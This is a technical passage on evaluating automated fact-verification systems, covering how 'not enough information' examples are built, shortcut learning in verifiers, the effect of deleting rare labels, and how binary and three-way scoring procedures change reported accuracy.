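Merging datasets can also create an artificial NEI class. The benchmark in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) takes all 1,025 of its NEI claims from CliniFact, a set of clinical research claims, and all 152 of its contradicted claims from SciFact. Its supported claims come from both, 562 from CliniFact and about 300 from SciFact. A classifier that only detected the source dataset could label every CliniFact claim NEI and every SciFact claim supported, and be right about 65% of the time, compared with a majority baseline of 50.4%.

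The definition of NEI also varies. FEVER labels "Shakira is Canadian" NEI, but Aly and colleagues label it refuted because they asked annotators whether the claim would have misled them. The prompt in *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, defines NEI to cover both unrelated and insufficient documents.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, reports that a judge model without an explicit rule treats a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention it. Its prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim.

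### The NEI-CAP experiment

Qiu and colleagues used a protocol they call NEI-CAP to test how much it matters how NEI examples are made. They built five versions of a SciFact test set, each with 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples. The versions differed only in the text paired with the NEI claims: an empty marker, a random passage, a non-decisive sentence from a predictable position in a document, a search result that resembled the claim without settling it, or non-decisive text from a document cited for the claim.

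They trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model often used for classification, on each construction and tested it on all five. No claim appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the F1 for the NEI label, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Trained on | Empty marker | Fixed position | Random passage | Search result | Cited document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
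| Empty marker | 100% | 94.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed position | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random passage | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 29.4% |
| Search result | 72.5% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 56.1% |
| Cited document | 76.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 57.8% |

The verifier trained on empty markers identified every NEI example that had a marker and none that had a related passage. Since 61 of the 177 examples are NEI, its accuracy would be 34.5 points lower on the test with related passages, even though both tests have the same label mix.

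The verifier trained on empty markers had probably learned that short evidence means NEI. The study's averages imply that the evidence is about 265 tokens long for a supported or refuted example, 2 for an empty marker, 22 for a sentence from a fixed position and 182 for a random passage. The verifier did well on the 22-token sentences but failed completely on the random passages, although an unrelated passage ought to be easy to recognise as insufficient.

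Qiu and colleagues repeated the marker training with five seeds each for DeBERTa and two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT. In all 15 runs, NEI F1 was 100% on markers and 0% on both kinds of related text.

The marker-trained verifier has a macro-F1 of 68.4% and the search-trained one 52.9% when each is given a test whose "not enough information" examples were made the same way as those in its training data. These scores alone would hide the marker-trained verifier's failure on the search-result test, where its macro-F1 drops to 27.7%.

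### Hard examples checked by people

Text related to a claim may still support or refute it, so two annotators judged 250 candidate examples from the search and cited-document constructions without seeing the labels or how each example was made. They judged 27 (10.8%) not to be valid NEI, because the evidence supported the claim in 14 cases and refuted it in 13. A verifier that made no mistakes would therefore get only about 89% recall against the automatic labels.

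The annotators agreed on 94.4% of the examples, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed only 54.9% of the time on why the evidence fell short, for example whether it covered only the broad topic or only part of the claim.

Of the 223 valid examples, 195 counted as hard, and 54 of those belonged to claims outside the training data. The table shows how many of these 54 examples DeBERTa recognised after different kinds of training.

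| NEI examples in training | Recall on the 54 checked examples |
|---|---|
| Empty marker | 0% |
| Fixed position | 0% |
| Random passage | 21.6% |
| Cited document | 67.9% |
| Search result | 69.1% |
| Mixture of the three easy constructions | 17.8% |
| Mixture of search results and cited documents | 77.0% |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5% |

The marker-trained verifier identified none of the 54 NEI examples, so the 95% interval for its true recall on NEI runs from 0% to 6.6%. It labelled 87% of the examples supported and the rest refuted. On average, it gave NEI a probability of 1.3%, "supported" 54% and "refuted" 45%. These are high-confidence errors, as Qiu and colleagues call them, only in the sense that the verifier gave NEI a very low probability. It did not strongly favour either of the other two labels.

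Training on all five constructions worked best, but the verifier's NEI F1 was still lower on the two hard constructions (about 80%) than on the three easy ones (about 90%). The mixtures combined the separate training sets, so the largest mixture may have done best partly because it had more examples.

Human checking does not remove every shortcut. Qiu and colleagues also validated 114 NEI examples whose text came from the same document as the gold evidence. The marker-trained DeBERTa, which had missed all 54 of the other hard examples, classified 89.8% of these correctly, probably by using the length rule again, since their evidence averages only 24 tokens. A SciBERT model trained on fixed-position sentences classified all 114 correctly, but got only 0.6% right when given the same claims with their gold evidence, because it predicted NEI for nearly everything.

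### Fine-tuning a language model on easy examples

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. They first prompted it without further training, then fine-tuned copies on 831 examples each, with five seeds per construction, varying only the NEI evidence between constructions.

| Qwen version | NEI F1, empty markers | NEI F1, related text | Recall on the 54 checked examples | Refuted F1 |
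|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 84.7% | 79.3% | 96.3% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuned on empty markers | 100% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuned on related text | 92.0% | 83.4% | 90.0% | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned on all five constructions | 95.5% | 81.7% | 85.6% | 79.5% |

The prompted model's 96.3% recall overstates its performance, because it answered NEI for 45.3% of the main test examples when only 34.5% of the test examples were NEI. It also often missed refuted claims. Fine-tuning on related text or on all five constructions brought its answers close to the true label mix but lowered recall on the checked examples by a few points. After fine-tuning on empty markers, the model lost an ability it already had. Every version used the same number of training examples, and using all five constructions had no clear advantage over related text alone.

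The researchers left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct out of fine-tuning because its NEI F1 changed by up to 22 points when they reordered the answer options. The language-model result therefore comes from one modest-sized model.

The evidence outside SciFact is more limited. On a subset of FEVER, a simple word-frequency classifier trained on markers scored 100% on markers and 0% on search results. On HoVer, a model trained on markers recognised none of the examples with a missing fact, while one trained on missing facts had an F1 of 83.5% on them and 97.3% on markers. Nobody checked the NEI labels in these two controls.

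The human-checked set is also small, and Qiu and colleagues chose its candidates for difficulty, so the 10.8% error rate may not apply to other search-based NEI data. Each construction method isolates one kind of insufficient evidence, whereas a working search system returns a mixture of irrelevant, partial, outdated and conflicting text. The study shows that verifiers trained on easy NEI examples can fail badly, but not how often published verifiers fail for this reason.

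### Removing part of the evidence

Deleting part of the evidence that settles a claim can also produce an NEI example. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted whole sentences or small grammatical units, such as a date or an adverb, from the evidence in FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They used claims that three fine-tuned models had all labelled correctly with the full evidence, then asked people whether the shortened evidence was still sufficient.

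Annotators reviewed a sample of 1,000 cases in which all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, and disagreed with the models in 430 of them. When all three models switched to "not enough information", annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. The models therefore tended to miss gaps in the evidence but seldom reported gaps that annotators did not see. They were worst at detecting a missing adverbial phrase (21% accuracy) and best at detecting a missing date (63%).

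Adding shortened evidence to the training data raised BERT's macro-F1 on the shortened HoVer examples from 58.2% to 75.0% and raised its score on the ordinary test by about a point.

But deleting part of the evidence does not always produce an NEI example. In a further 1,000 cases the models disagreed. Across all 3,000 cases, the annotators judged the remaining evidence sufficient in 775 (26%), usually because the deleted words had no bearing on the claim, and sometimes because the same fact appeared elsewhere in the text. That share is too high to ignore, though it is not the error rate for deletion in general, because the sample was balanced by the models' answers.

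*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, uses stricter checks for deletions. The removed fact must not appear anywhere in the note, even as a paraphrase, every other fact must remain, and the note must read naturally. The checking models received only the note. When they also received the consultation transcript, they rejected valid deletions because the fact was still in the transcript.

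### Claims that no evidence refutes

The evidence needed to label a natural claim "refuted" may never have existed. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No reliable source had reported that the vaccines would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption, that the vaccines used an ingredient taken from sharks.

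The researchers traced how fact-checkers had refuted 75 such claims. In 20 cases the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 they had to know where the claim came from to rebut its reasoning or show its source was unreliable. In five they concluded that no trusted evidence supported it, and in one they relied on experts. A verifier that reads only the claim and some trusted text should answer NEI in most of these cases, but that answer will count as wrong in a dataset that copies the fact-checkers' verdicts.

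Datasets sometimes supply the missing evidence by accident, when a search finds articles written after the claim was checked. Glockner and colleagues looked for such leaks in MultiFC, a large collection of claims from fact-checking sites. Automatic patterns flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims, and a manual check found leaks in 32 of 100 claims that the patterns had not flagged. None of the ten datasets of real-world misinformation they surveyed had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks.

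*Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) addresses the leaks with *Politi-Fact-Only*, a dataset that keeps only facts that existed before each claim was made. This makes the evidence more realistic but can leave too little of it to justify the original verdict.

NEI remains hard to predict for natural claims. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the not-enough-evidence or the conflicting-evidence class.

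### Claim-only and evidence-only models

Testing a claim-only model, which sees the claim without its evidence, is an easy control that can reveal shortcuts before anyone reads the examples. Such a model cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient, so if it scores better than guessing, the wording or topic of the claims gives away some of the labels. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models labelled FEVER claims from their text alone. One likely reason is that the people who altered the claims often added explicit negations, which Pan and colleagues describe as a common bias in crowd-written data. Aly and colleagues checked their claims for words that give away the label while building FEVEROUS. The control matters for natural claims too, including those in *CHEF* (2022), a Chinese dataset of 10,000 real-world claims.

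Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict verdicts for MultiFC's PolitiFact claims from the evidence alone. It reached a macro-F1 of 52.0%, compared with 52.6% when it was also given the claim. The two scores fell to 22.1% and 25.6% on claims whose evidence had no detected leaks of already published verdicts, which suggests the model had mostly relied on those leaks.

Models given only the evidence can also detect how NEI examples were made. In Qiu and colleagues' FEVER control, a word-frequency classifier trained on search results had an NEI F1 of 31.3% without the claims and 37.3% with them, so the claims added little. A model that used only evidence length and word overlap between claim and evidence scored higher, at 40.6%.

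Low scores on these controls do not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A shortcut may depend on the claim and the evidence together, as word overlap does, and neither control can detect that kind.

### A procedure for NEI examples

1. Record the construction of every NEI example, with the source of the text and the search method if there was one. Keep all versions of a claim in the same split, so that a verifier cannot memorise the claim in training and meet it again in the test. Compare evidence length and word overlap across the labels.

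2. Train a claim-only model and an evidence-only model on the same data as the verifier. Compare their scores with the majority baseline and with guessing by label frequency, and report them beside the verifier's score.

3. Have at least two people check a random sample of the NEI examples without seeing the labels. If 10 of 100 turn out to be supported or refuted, the error rate is about 10%, with a margin of roughly 6 points. Correct or remove the bad examples, and check more if the margin is too wide to be useful.

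4. Report NEI recall separately for each construction, with its margin. A recall of 70% on 61 examples has a margin of 11.5 points. Include at least one construction with related text that people have checked, and say how often the verifier calls those examples supported, because accepting a claim without enough evidence is usually the costliest error. If the system has a rule that overrides the verifier's answer with NEI, count those cases separately, as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does.

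## Leaving rare labels out

Many datasets of natural claims have a label beyond the usual three, for claims that are partly true or on which the evidence is divided. Evaluators often remove these claims before testing. The label may have too few examples to measure accuracy reliably, or the system may have no matching answer. Some labels are also so ambiguous that a wrong answer proves little.

Strong and colleagues made two such deletions when they prepared English data for their three-label system.

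### Mixture, unproven and disputed claims

The larger deletion was from PubHealth, a dataset of 11,832 health claims labelled true, false, unproven or mixture. Kotonya and Toni (2020) collected the claims for *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* from fact-checking sites, a site that reviews health news, and two news agencies. Strong and colleagues dropped the unproven and mixture claims because together they made up less than 10% of the data, and tested on the 987 true and false claims left in the test set.

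The real share of mixture and unproven claims is higher. Kotonya and Toni's source-by-source counts add up to 1,738 mixture and 348 unproven claims, or 17.6% of the dataset. (Their printed totals for these labels are lower and are inconsistent with the size of the dataset, but even those give 15%.) The dataset also includes 4,103 news agency headlines, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true because the agencies are reputable. Among the 7,729 claims from the other sources, 27% are mixture or unproven.

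One claim labelled "mixture" is that expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic. According to the fact-checkers, mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but mix that is merely past its date is not dangerous to healthy people. Weighing these two findings takes more judgement than reaching most true or false verdicts, and a score on the 987 remaining claims doesn't measure whether a system can do it.

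The other deletion was the extra label "disputed" from CLIMATE-FEVER. Diggelmann and colleagues gave this label to any claim that at least one of its five Wikipedia sentences supported and at least one refuted. One example is the claim that, according to an article in *Science*, carbon dioxide rose 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures did.

Strong and colleagues used three labels, so they removed the 154 disputed claims from a set of 1,535, leaving 1,381. Diggelmann and colleagues counted 153 disputed claims, but Pan and colleagues and *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) also ended up with 1,381 claims, so the released data probably contains 154.

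There is a reasonable case for this deletion, because a single annotation error can turn a supported claim into a disputed one. If a claim has one supporting sentence and four inconclusive ones, and annotators mistake an inconclusive sentence for a refuting one 2% of the time, 7.8% of such claims will be labelled disputed. Agreement between the annotators was low, so some of the 154 disputed claims are probably ordinary supported claims. However, Diggelmann and colleagues thought the disputed claims especially useful because such claims seem common in the real world, though they left them out of their own test to stay compatible with FEVER.

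### Accuracy on the full dataset

Strong and colleagues tested a system that builds a logical proof for each verdict. It labelled 706 of the 1,381 remaining claims correctly (51.1%). It can answer only supported, refuted or NEI, so it would have mislabelled all 154 disputed claims that were left out. Its accuracy on the full dataset would have been 706 / 1,535, or 46.0%.

More generally, let *a* be the reported accuracy and *d* the share of claims that the evaluator deleted. Then:

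(1 − *d*) × *a* ≤ accuracy on the full set ≤ (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d*

The lower end of the range applies if the system gets every deleted claim wrong, and the upper end applies if it gets them all right. For CLIMATE-FEVER, *d* is 10.0%, so the range is 46.0% to 56.0%. A system that cannot output the deleted label is always at the lower end.

The rule assumes that the system's answers to the remaining claims stay the same. A version with a fourth label would sometimes assign it to claims that the three-label version got right, and could score below 46.0%.

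For PubHealth, the same system reached 70.0% on the 987 claims. If the test set has the same label mix as the whole dataset, *d* is 17.6% and the full-set accuracy lies between 57.7% and 75.3%. If we also treat "unproven" as equivalent to NEI, which the system can predict, the upper limit falls to 60.6%. Mixture claims, 14.7% of the dataset, would then all be wrong, and only unproven claims, 2.9%, could add to the score.

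Deleting claims can also affect a comparison between two systems. If neither can answer "disputed", restoring the deleted claims keeps their order and slightly narrows the gap. Strong and colleagues prompted Llama 3 directly for a label, and it beat their system 58.6% to 51.1% on CLIMATE-FEVER without the disputed claims. On all 1,535 claims, the scores are 52.7% and 46.0%. But if only the trailing system can answer "disputed", it may overtake the leader on the full set when its deficit on the reduced set is less than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of claims deleted. For CLIMATE-FEVER, this threshold is 11.2 points.

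Macro-F1 falls more. The proof-building system's macro-F1 on the remaining claims is also 46.0%, but restoring the disputed claims adds a fourth F1 of zero to the average, which lowers it to at most 34.5%. The true figure would probably be lower still, because the system would give each disputed claim one of the other three labels, reducing that label's precision.

### Deletion from training data and from test data

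Deleting a label from the test data changes which claims the score covers, and a reader who knows *d* can partly correct for this with the rule above. If the label is also missing from the training data, a fine-tuned verifier never learns to predict it, and the reader can't calculate how the verifier would have performed if trained on the missing examples.

Strong and colleagues removed claims only from test data, since their system was not trained for the task. Pan and colleagues' whole-claim version of CLIMATE-FEVER has 1,103 training claims and 278 test claims. These add up to 1,381 of the original 1,535, so the disputed claims are missing from both sets. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) went further in one version, keeping only supported and refuted claims before splitting the data. By Diggelmann and colleagues' labels, that would leave 908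 claims.

If a label is in the test data but not in the training data, a fine-tuned verifier's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of test claims with that label. If a label is in the training data but not in the test data, the system can give an answer that is never correct. On PubHealth, Strong and colleagues' system could still answer NEI although no claim with a corresponding label remained, so some of its errors may be NEI answers, which a system restricted to two labels could not have given.

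### The "conflicting evidence" label in AVeriTeC

*AVeriTeC* keeps its rare fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". For example, it applies the label to a claim that the USA had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Those emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) bases its labels on *AVeriTeC*'s four.

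The label has become rarer as the organisers have added new claims for their competitions. It covers 6.3% of the original 1,000 test claims. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) added 1,215 more in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and 4.1% of those have the label. For the next competition, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 newer claims, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, of which only 1.7% have it. The 2026 competition used claims that come with images, and Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that 2.0% of its 352 test claims have the label.

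These shares may understate how common such claims are. The organisers discard a claim if two rounds of annotation both end in disagreement about the verdict, and annotators probably disagree more often about mixed claims than about clear ones.

The table gives each system's score on the claims with each label. A correct verdict counts only if the system also found enough of the annotators' evidence, so the scores are usually lower than recall. The claim counts were calculated from the published percentages.

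| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025: number of claims** | 222 | 719 | 42 | 17 |
| Winner (CTU AIC) | 18% | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Average of seven teams | 22% | 28% | 3% | 2% |
| **2026: number of claims** | 49 | 275 | 21 | 7 |
| Winner (HUMANE) | 65% | 57% | 0% | 29% |
| Second place (ADA-AGGR) | 63% | 57% | 5% | 0% |

The 6% is one claim out of 17 (95% Wilson interval 1% to 27%), and the 29% is two out of seven (8% to 64%). Zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to 35%, so the 2026 data cannot show that HUMANE is better at this label than the teams that scored zero.

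The seven claims still affected the competition. HUMANE got 192 claims right and ADA-AGGR got 189, and two of the three claims separating them were conflicting ones. If the organisers had deleted the label, HUMANE would have led by 190 to 189.

Systems mostly label conflicting claims as refuted. In the 2025 competition, evaluators, most of them from the competing teams, read evidence that the systems had retrieved and chose their own verdicts. They judged 17 cases to be conflicting, of which the systems had labelled 11 "refuted", four "supported" and only one "conflicting". Refuted claims made up 72% of the test set, so "refuted" is a reasonable guess when a system is unsure.

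Better evidence alone may not solve this. The baseline in the original AVeriTeC paper had an F1 of only 15% on conflicting claims even with gold evidence, compared with 48% on supported and 74% on refuted claims. It was a small fine-tuned model from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the reason for the failure is still relevant. The baseline used almost the same rule as CLIMATE-FEVER, calling a claim conflicting whenever one piece of evidence supported it and another refuted it. Only 10% of its "conflicting" answers were correct. The errors often came from mistaking background information about a supported claim for refuting evidence.

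Competitors can also stop their systems from predicting a label. In the 2024 competition, the team Papelo blocked its model from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting" because the model chose them too often. Papelo scored zero on both labels, which covered about 15% of the claims, and still came fifth of 21 teams. The winner gained on these labels, according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, so ignoring them was not the best strategy. But on the 2025 test set, a team that never answers "conflicting" loses at most 1.7 points. If the organisers used macro-F1, the label would make up a quarter of the score.

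### Alternatives to deletion

The simplest alternative is to keep the label and report its recall with an interval and the number of claims. With seven or 17 claims, the interval will be too wide to rank systems, but it will show readers that the ranking is uncertain. A sensible headline score is accuracy on all the claims, with macro-F1 over the common labels beside it, because a four-label macro-F1 can move by several points when the prediction for one rare-label claim changes.

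More examples narrow the interval. Estimating a recall of 50% to within 10 points takes 96 claims with the rare label. If 1.7% of claims have that label, an evaluator would have to annotate about 5,600 random claims to find that many. Pooling the three AVeriTeC test sets gives about 130, although newer models are more likely to have seen the older claims in training.

A targeted search for rare labels takes less effort than random collection. Fact-checkers mostly pick false or misleading claims, so AVeriTeC collected every claim from its time period that fact-checkers had rated as supported. An evaluator could do the same with mixed verdicts, and there are probably plenty, since PubHealth has 1,738 mixture claims. The resulting test set would contain too many mixed claims, so the evaluator would need to reweight accuracy to a realistic mix of labels.

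Another way to keep the claims is to merge their label with a neighbouring one. *GraphCheck* (2025) merges PubHealth's false, mixture and unproven labels into a single "unsupported" label. A system then gets the same credit for rejecting a half-true claim as for rejecting a false one.

Pan and colleagues avoided the problem in a second version of CLIMATE-FEVER by judging each evidence sentence separately. Each sentence gets one of the three usual labels, so they could keep all 7,675 claim-sentence pairs, including 770 from disputed claims. However, this version does not test whether a system can combine conflicting sentences into one verdict.

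The evaluator can also let the system abstain. An abstention differs from an NEI answer, which is a judgement about the evidence and can be wrong. Suppose the proof-building system declined to answer 200 of the 1,535 CLIMATE-FEVER claims, 80 of them disputed, and would have answered 50 of the other 120 correctly. It would then get 656 of the remaining 1,335 claims right, raising its accuracy on the claims it answers from 46.0% to 49.1%.

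That gain is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the share of claims the system answered, here 87%, because a system can raise its accuracy by declining everything difficult. The evaluator should also compare abstention rates for disputed claims and other claims. In this example the system declines 52% of the disputed claims and 9% of the others, so it recognises many of the disputed ones. Equal rates would mean that it abstains whether or not the evidence conflicts.

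If an evaluator deletes a label, the paper should report the number of deleted claims and the system's answers to them. Running the system on the 154 disputed climate claims would take almost no extra work, and the answers would show how often it calls a disputed claim supported.

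## Reducing three labels to two

Evaluators sometimes remove NEI as well. This is a much larger change than removing a rare label, because NEI covers a quarter of FEVER. Researchers call the result "binary" or "two-way" fact verification, but they use those names for at least four procedures, which can give the same system quite different scores.

### Four procedures called "binary"

| Procedure | NEI claims | NEI answers | Question it answers |
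|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Left out of the test | Not allowed | When the evidence settles a claim, can the system tell which way? |
| Penalised NEI | Left out of the test | Count as errors | How often does the system reach the right verdict on a claim that the evidence settles? |
| Merging | Join refuted claims as "not supported" | Count as "not supported" | Does the evidence support the claim? |
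| Two-label training | Left out of training and test | Impossible | How good is a verifier built only for settled claims? |

Forcing the system to choose between two labels suits a newsroom where a researcher has already found the decisive document. Penalising NEI answers also measures how often the system gives that answer when the evidence is clear. Strong and colleagues scored their PubHealth claims this way.

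Merging "not enough information" (NEI) with refuted suits software that flags sentences its sources do not support, because an editor wants to see invented sentences as well as contradicted ones. *GraphCheck* merges the labels this way. A platform that acts only on refuted claims would merge NEI with supported instead.

Training with two labels changes the verifier as well as the test, so a three-label verifier's answers are not enough to calculate a two-label verifier's score. Pan and colleagues trained and tested verifiers with two labels and with three, and the next section gives their results.

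### The Danish confusion matrix under each procedure

Nørregaard and Derczynski published the full confusion matrix for their best Danish verifier, XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual model with 550 million parameters. They split the claims into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fine-tuning it on the other nine, so the matrix covers the whole dataset.

| Correct label | Answered NEI | Answered refuted | Answered supported | Total |
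|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEI | 1,118 | 7 | 2 | 1,127 |
| Refuted | 6 | 1,643 | 507 | 2,156 |
| Supported | 4 | 441 | 2,679 | 3,124 |
| Total | 1,128 | 2,091 | 3,188 | 6,407 |

With three labels, the verifier gets 5,440 of 6,407 claims right, an accuracy of 84.9%. Its F1 is 99.2% on NEI, 77.4% on refuted and 84.9% on supported, so its macro-F1 is 87.1%.

Without the NEI claims, 5,280 remain, and it labels 4,322 of them correctly. Penalised NEI therefore gives 81.9%. Forced choice would turn the ten NEI answers on these claims into verdicts, some of them correct, for a score between 81.9% and 82.0%. (The ten answers matter much more to macro-F1. It is 81.2% over the two remaining labels, but scikit-learn's default would include NEI as a zero and return 54.1%.)

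The score falls because NEI was the easy label. Nørregaard and Derczynski gave each NEI claim a random piece of evidence, and the verifier recognised 99.2% of those claims. In general:

accuracy without NEI = (accuracy − NEI share × NEI recall) / (1 − NEI share)

Here, accuracy after deleting NEI is (0.8491 − 0.1759 × 0.992) / 0.8241 = 0.819. Deleting NEI therefore raises accuracy when the system's NEI recall is below its overall accuracy and lowers it when NEI recall is higher.

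Merging NEI with refuted gives 5,453 correct answers, or 85.1%. The 13 additional correct answers are claims on which the verifier had confused the two labels. Merging cannot lower accuracy, since every correct answer stays correct, but it can lower macro-F1. Here macro-F1 drops from 87.1% to 85.1% because the near-perfect F1 on NEI no longer counts for a third of the average.

A verifier trained on two labels would probably score close to 82% on the Danish claims that are supported or refuted, because this three-label verifier almost never mistook them for NEI. On the whole dataset, it would also have to give a verdict on the 1,127 NEI claims and would get all of them wrong. If it scored 82% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 67%.

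The matrix gives a weighted F1 of 84.9%, but the paper's headline result for the same model is 90.2%. Averaging over the ten test parts can't explain a five-point gap, because the average accuracy over equal-sized parts is the overall accuracy, and weighted F1 stays close to accuracy. One of the two figures probably comes from another run or contains a mistake. If the matrix is right, the model is level with mBERT, a much smaller model with a reported weighted F1 of 85.0%.

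### A verifier that is weak on NEI

Deletion has the opposite effect on a verifier that struggles with undecided claims. Here is an invented example with 100 claims per label.

| Correct label | Answered NEI | Answered refuted | Answered supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEI | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Refuted | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Supported | 10 | 5 | 85 |

The verifier's three-way accuracy is 200/300, or 66.7%. Its recall on NEI claims is only 40%, so deleting them raises accuracy to 160/200, or 80.0%, if NEI answers on the remaining claims count as errors. Forced choice gives between 80.0% and 90.0%, depending on how the verifier would have labelled the 20 settled claims it called NEI. An evaluator can only get the exact figure by rerunning the verifier without the NEI option. Merging gives 235/300, or 78.3%.

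This verifier scores 18 points lower than the Danish one with three labels and two points lower under penalised NEI, although it accepts 35% of the claims that lack sufficient evidence.

### Correcting for chance

A two-way task is also easier to guess. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a system has covered:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

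A system that can label 40% of claims correctly and guesses the rest at random would score, on average, 40% + 60%/3 = 60% on a balanced three-way task and 40% + 60%/2 = 70% on a balanced two-way task. Chance accuracy is 1/3 with three labels and 1/2 with two, so the chance-corrected scores are (0.60 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.40 and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

When labels are uneven, chance accuracy can be calculated using how often the system gives each answer, as it is for MCC. The chance-corrected score is then Cohen's kappa. These are the values for the two matrices.

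| Procedure | Danish accuracy | Danish corrected | Invented accuracy | Invented corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 84.9% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| Penalised NEI | 81.9% | 0.62 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| Merging | 85.1% | 0.70 | 78.3% | 0.55 |

Merging raised the Danish accuracy slightly but lowered the corrected score. For the invented verifier, merging raised accuracy by nearly 12 points but the corrected score by only 0.05, so most of the accuracy gain came from easier guessing. Most of the gain from deletion remains after correction, because this verifier is better at settled claims than at undecided ones.

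Chance correction removes the benefit of guessing, but it does not make two tasks equally hard. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same 17,856 claims from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact with five, three or two labels to choose from. The labels are degrees of truth, with "half true" in the middle. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, when it had web search results as evidence.

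| Labels | Accuracy | Guessing by label frequency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 0.24 |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 0.35 |
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 0.47 |

The corrected score still nearly doubles from five labels to two. With coarser labels, near misses such as "mostly true" for "true" count as correct, which helps a model a lot if it often picks a neighbouring label. The two-label figure is a little uncertain because the paper reports a micro-F1 of 74.7% and an accuracy of 73.4%, which should be equal when every claim gets one answer.

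The result also depends on which class the middle label is merged into. Sahitaj and colleagues put "half true" with the true claims, which made the two classes nearly equal (53% and 47%). If they had put it with the false claims, a system that always answered "false" would have scored 67%.

### HoVer and the line between refuted and NEI

Some datasets are two-way because people could not apply three labels consistently. HoVer, whose claims need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles, began with the usual three. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, had five annotators label each claim and kept the claims on which at least three agreed. They then had another annotator label a sample of 100. The new labels matched the majority's for only 63% of the sample, but for 90% when refuted and NEI were merged into "not supported".

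Of the 37 disagreements, 27 were about whether a claim was refuted or merely unproven. Merging these two labels improves agreement even after correcting for chance, from about 0.45 to 0.80 if all labels were equally common. In one example, the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence names a 2010 film by an English one. The evidence seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year, so the right label is NEI. A claim that combines several facts leaves many such possibilities open.

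Merging the labels was reasonable for HoVer, whose main purpose is to test search, but it means that a failed search can produce a correct label. A verifier that receives incomplete evidence will tend to answer "not supported", which is correct for half of the claims in HoVer's balanced development set. The baseline system of Jiang and colleagues labelled 73.7% of the development claims correctly with the evidence it had found, but it both found all the evidence and chose the right label for only 14.9%. The same kind of model reached 81.2% accuracy with complete evidence and 63.7% with none. The latter is about 14 points above guessing, so the model can predict some labels from the wording of the claims alone.

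### Checking generated text against its source

Two-way labels are used most to check whether a source document supports a sentence generated by a language model. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the leaderboard for the main benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, calls this property "grounded factuality". Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) assembled LLM-AggreFact in *MiniCheck* from ten existing datasets with human labels, and the leaderboard has since added an eleventh.

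The pooled datasets used different labels. Five already had only two, while the other five distinguished full support from partial support, and some had further labels for contradicted or irrelevant cases. Tang and colleagues kept full support as "supported" and made everything else "unsupported". They dropped the separate label for contradictions because contradictions are rare in the benchmark. A high score therefore does not show that a checker can tell a sentence that contradicts its source from one that adds a detail the source lacks. The difference matters to an editor, who would correct the first sentence but might only need a citation for the second.

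The share of unsupported claims ranges from 8% in RAGTruth, the largest dataset, to 77% in REVEAL. A rule that gave every claim its dataset's most frequent label would score 84.2% on plain accuracy over the whole pool. The leaderboard instead computes balanced accuracy within each dataset and averages the eleven results equally, so the same rule scores exactly 50%.

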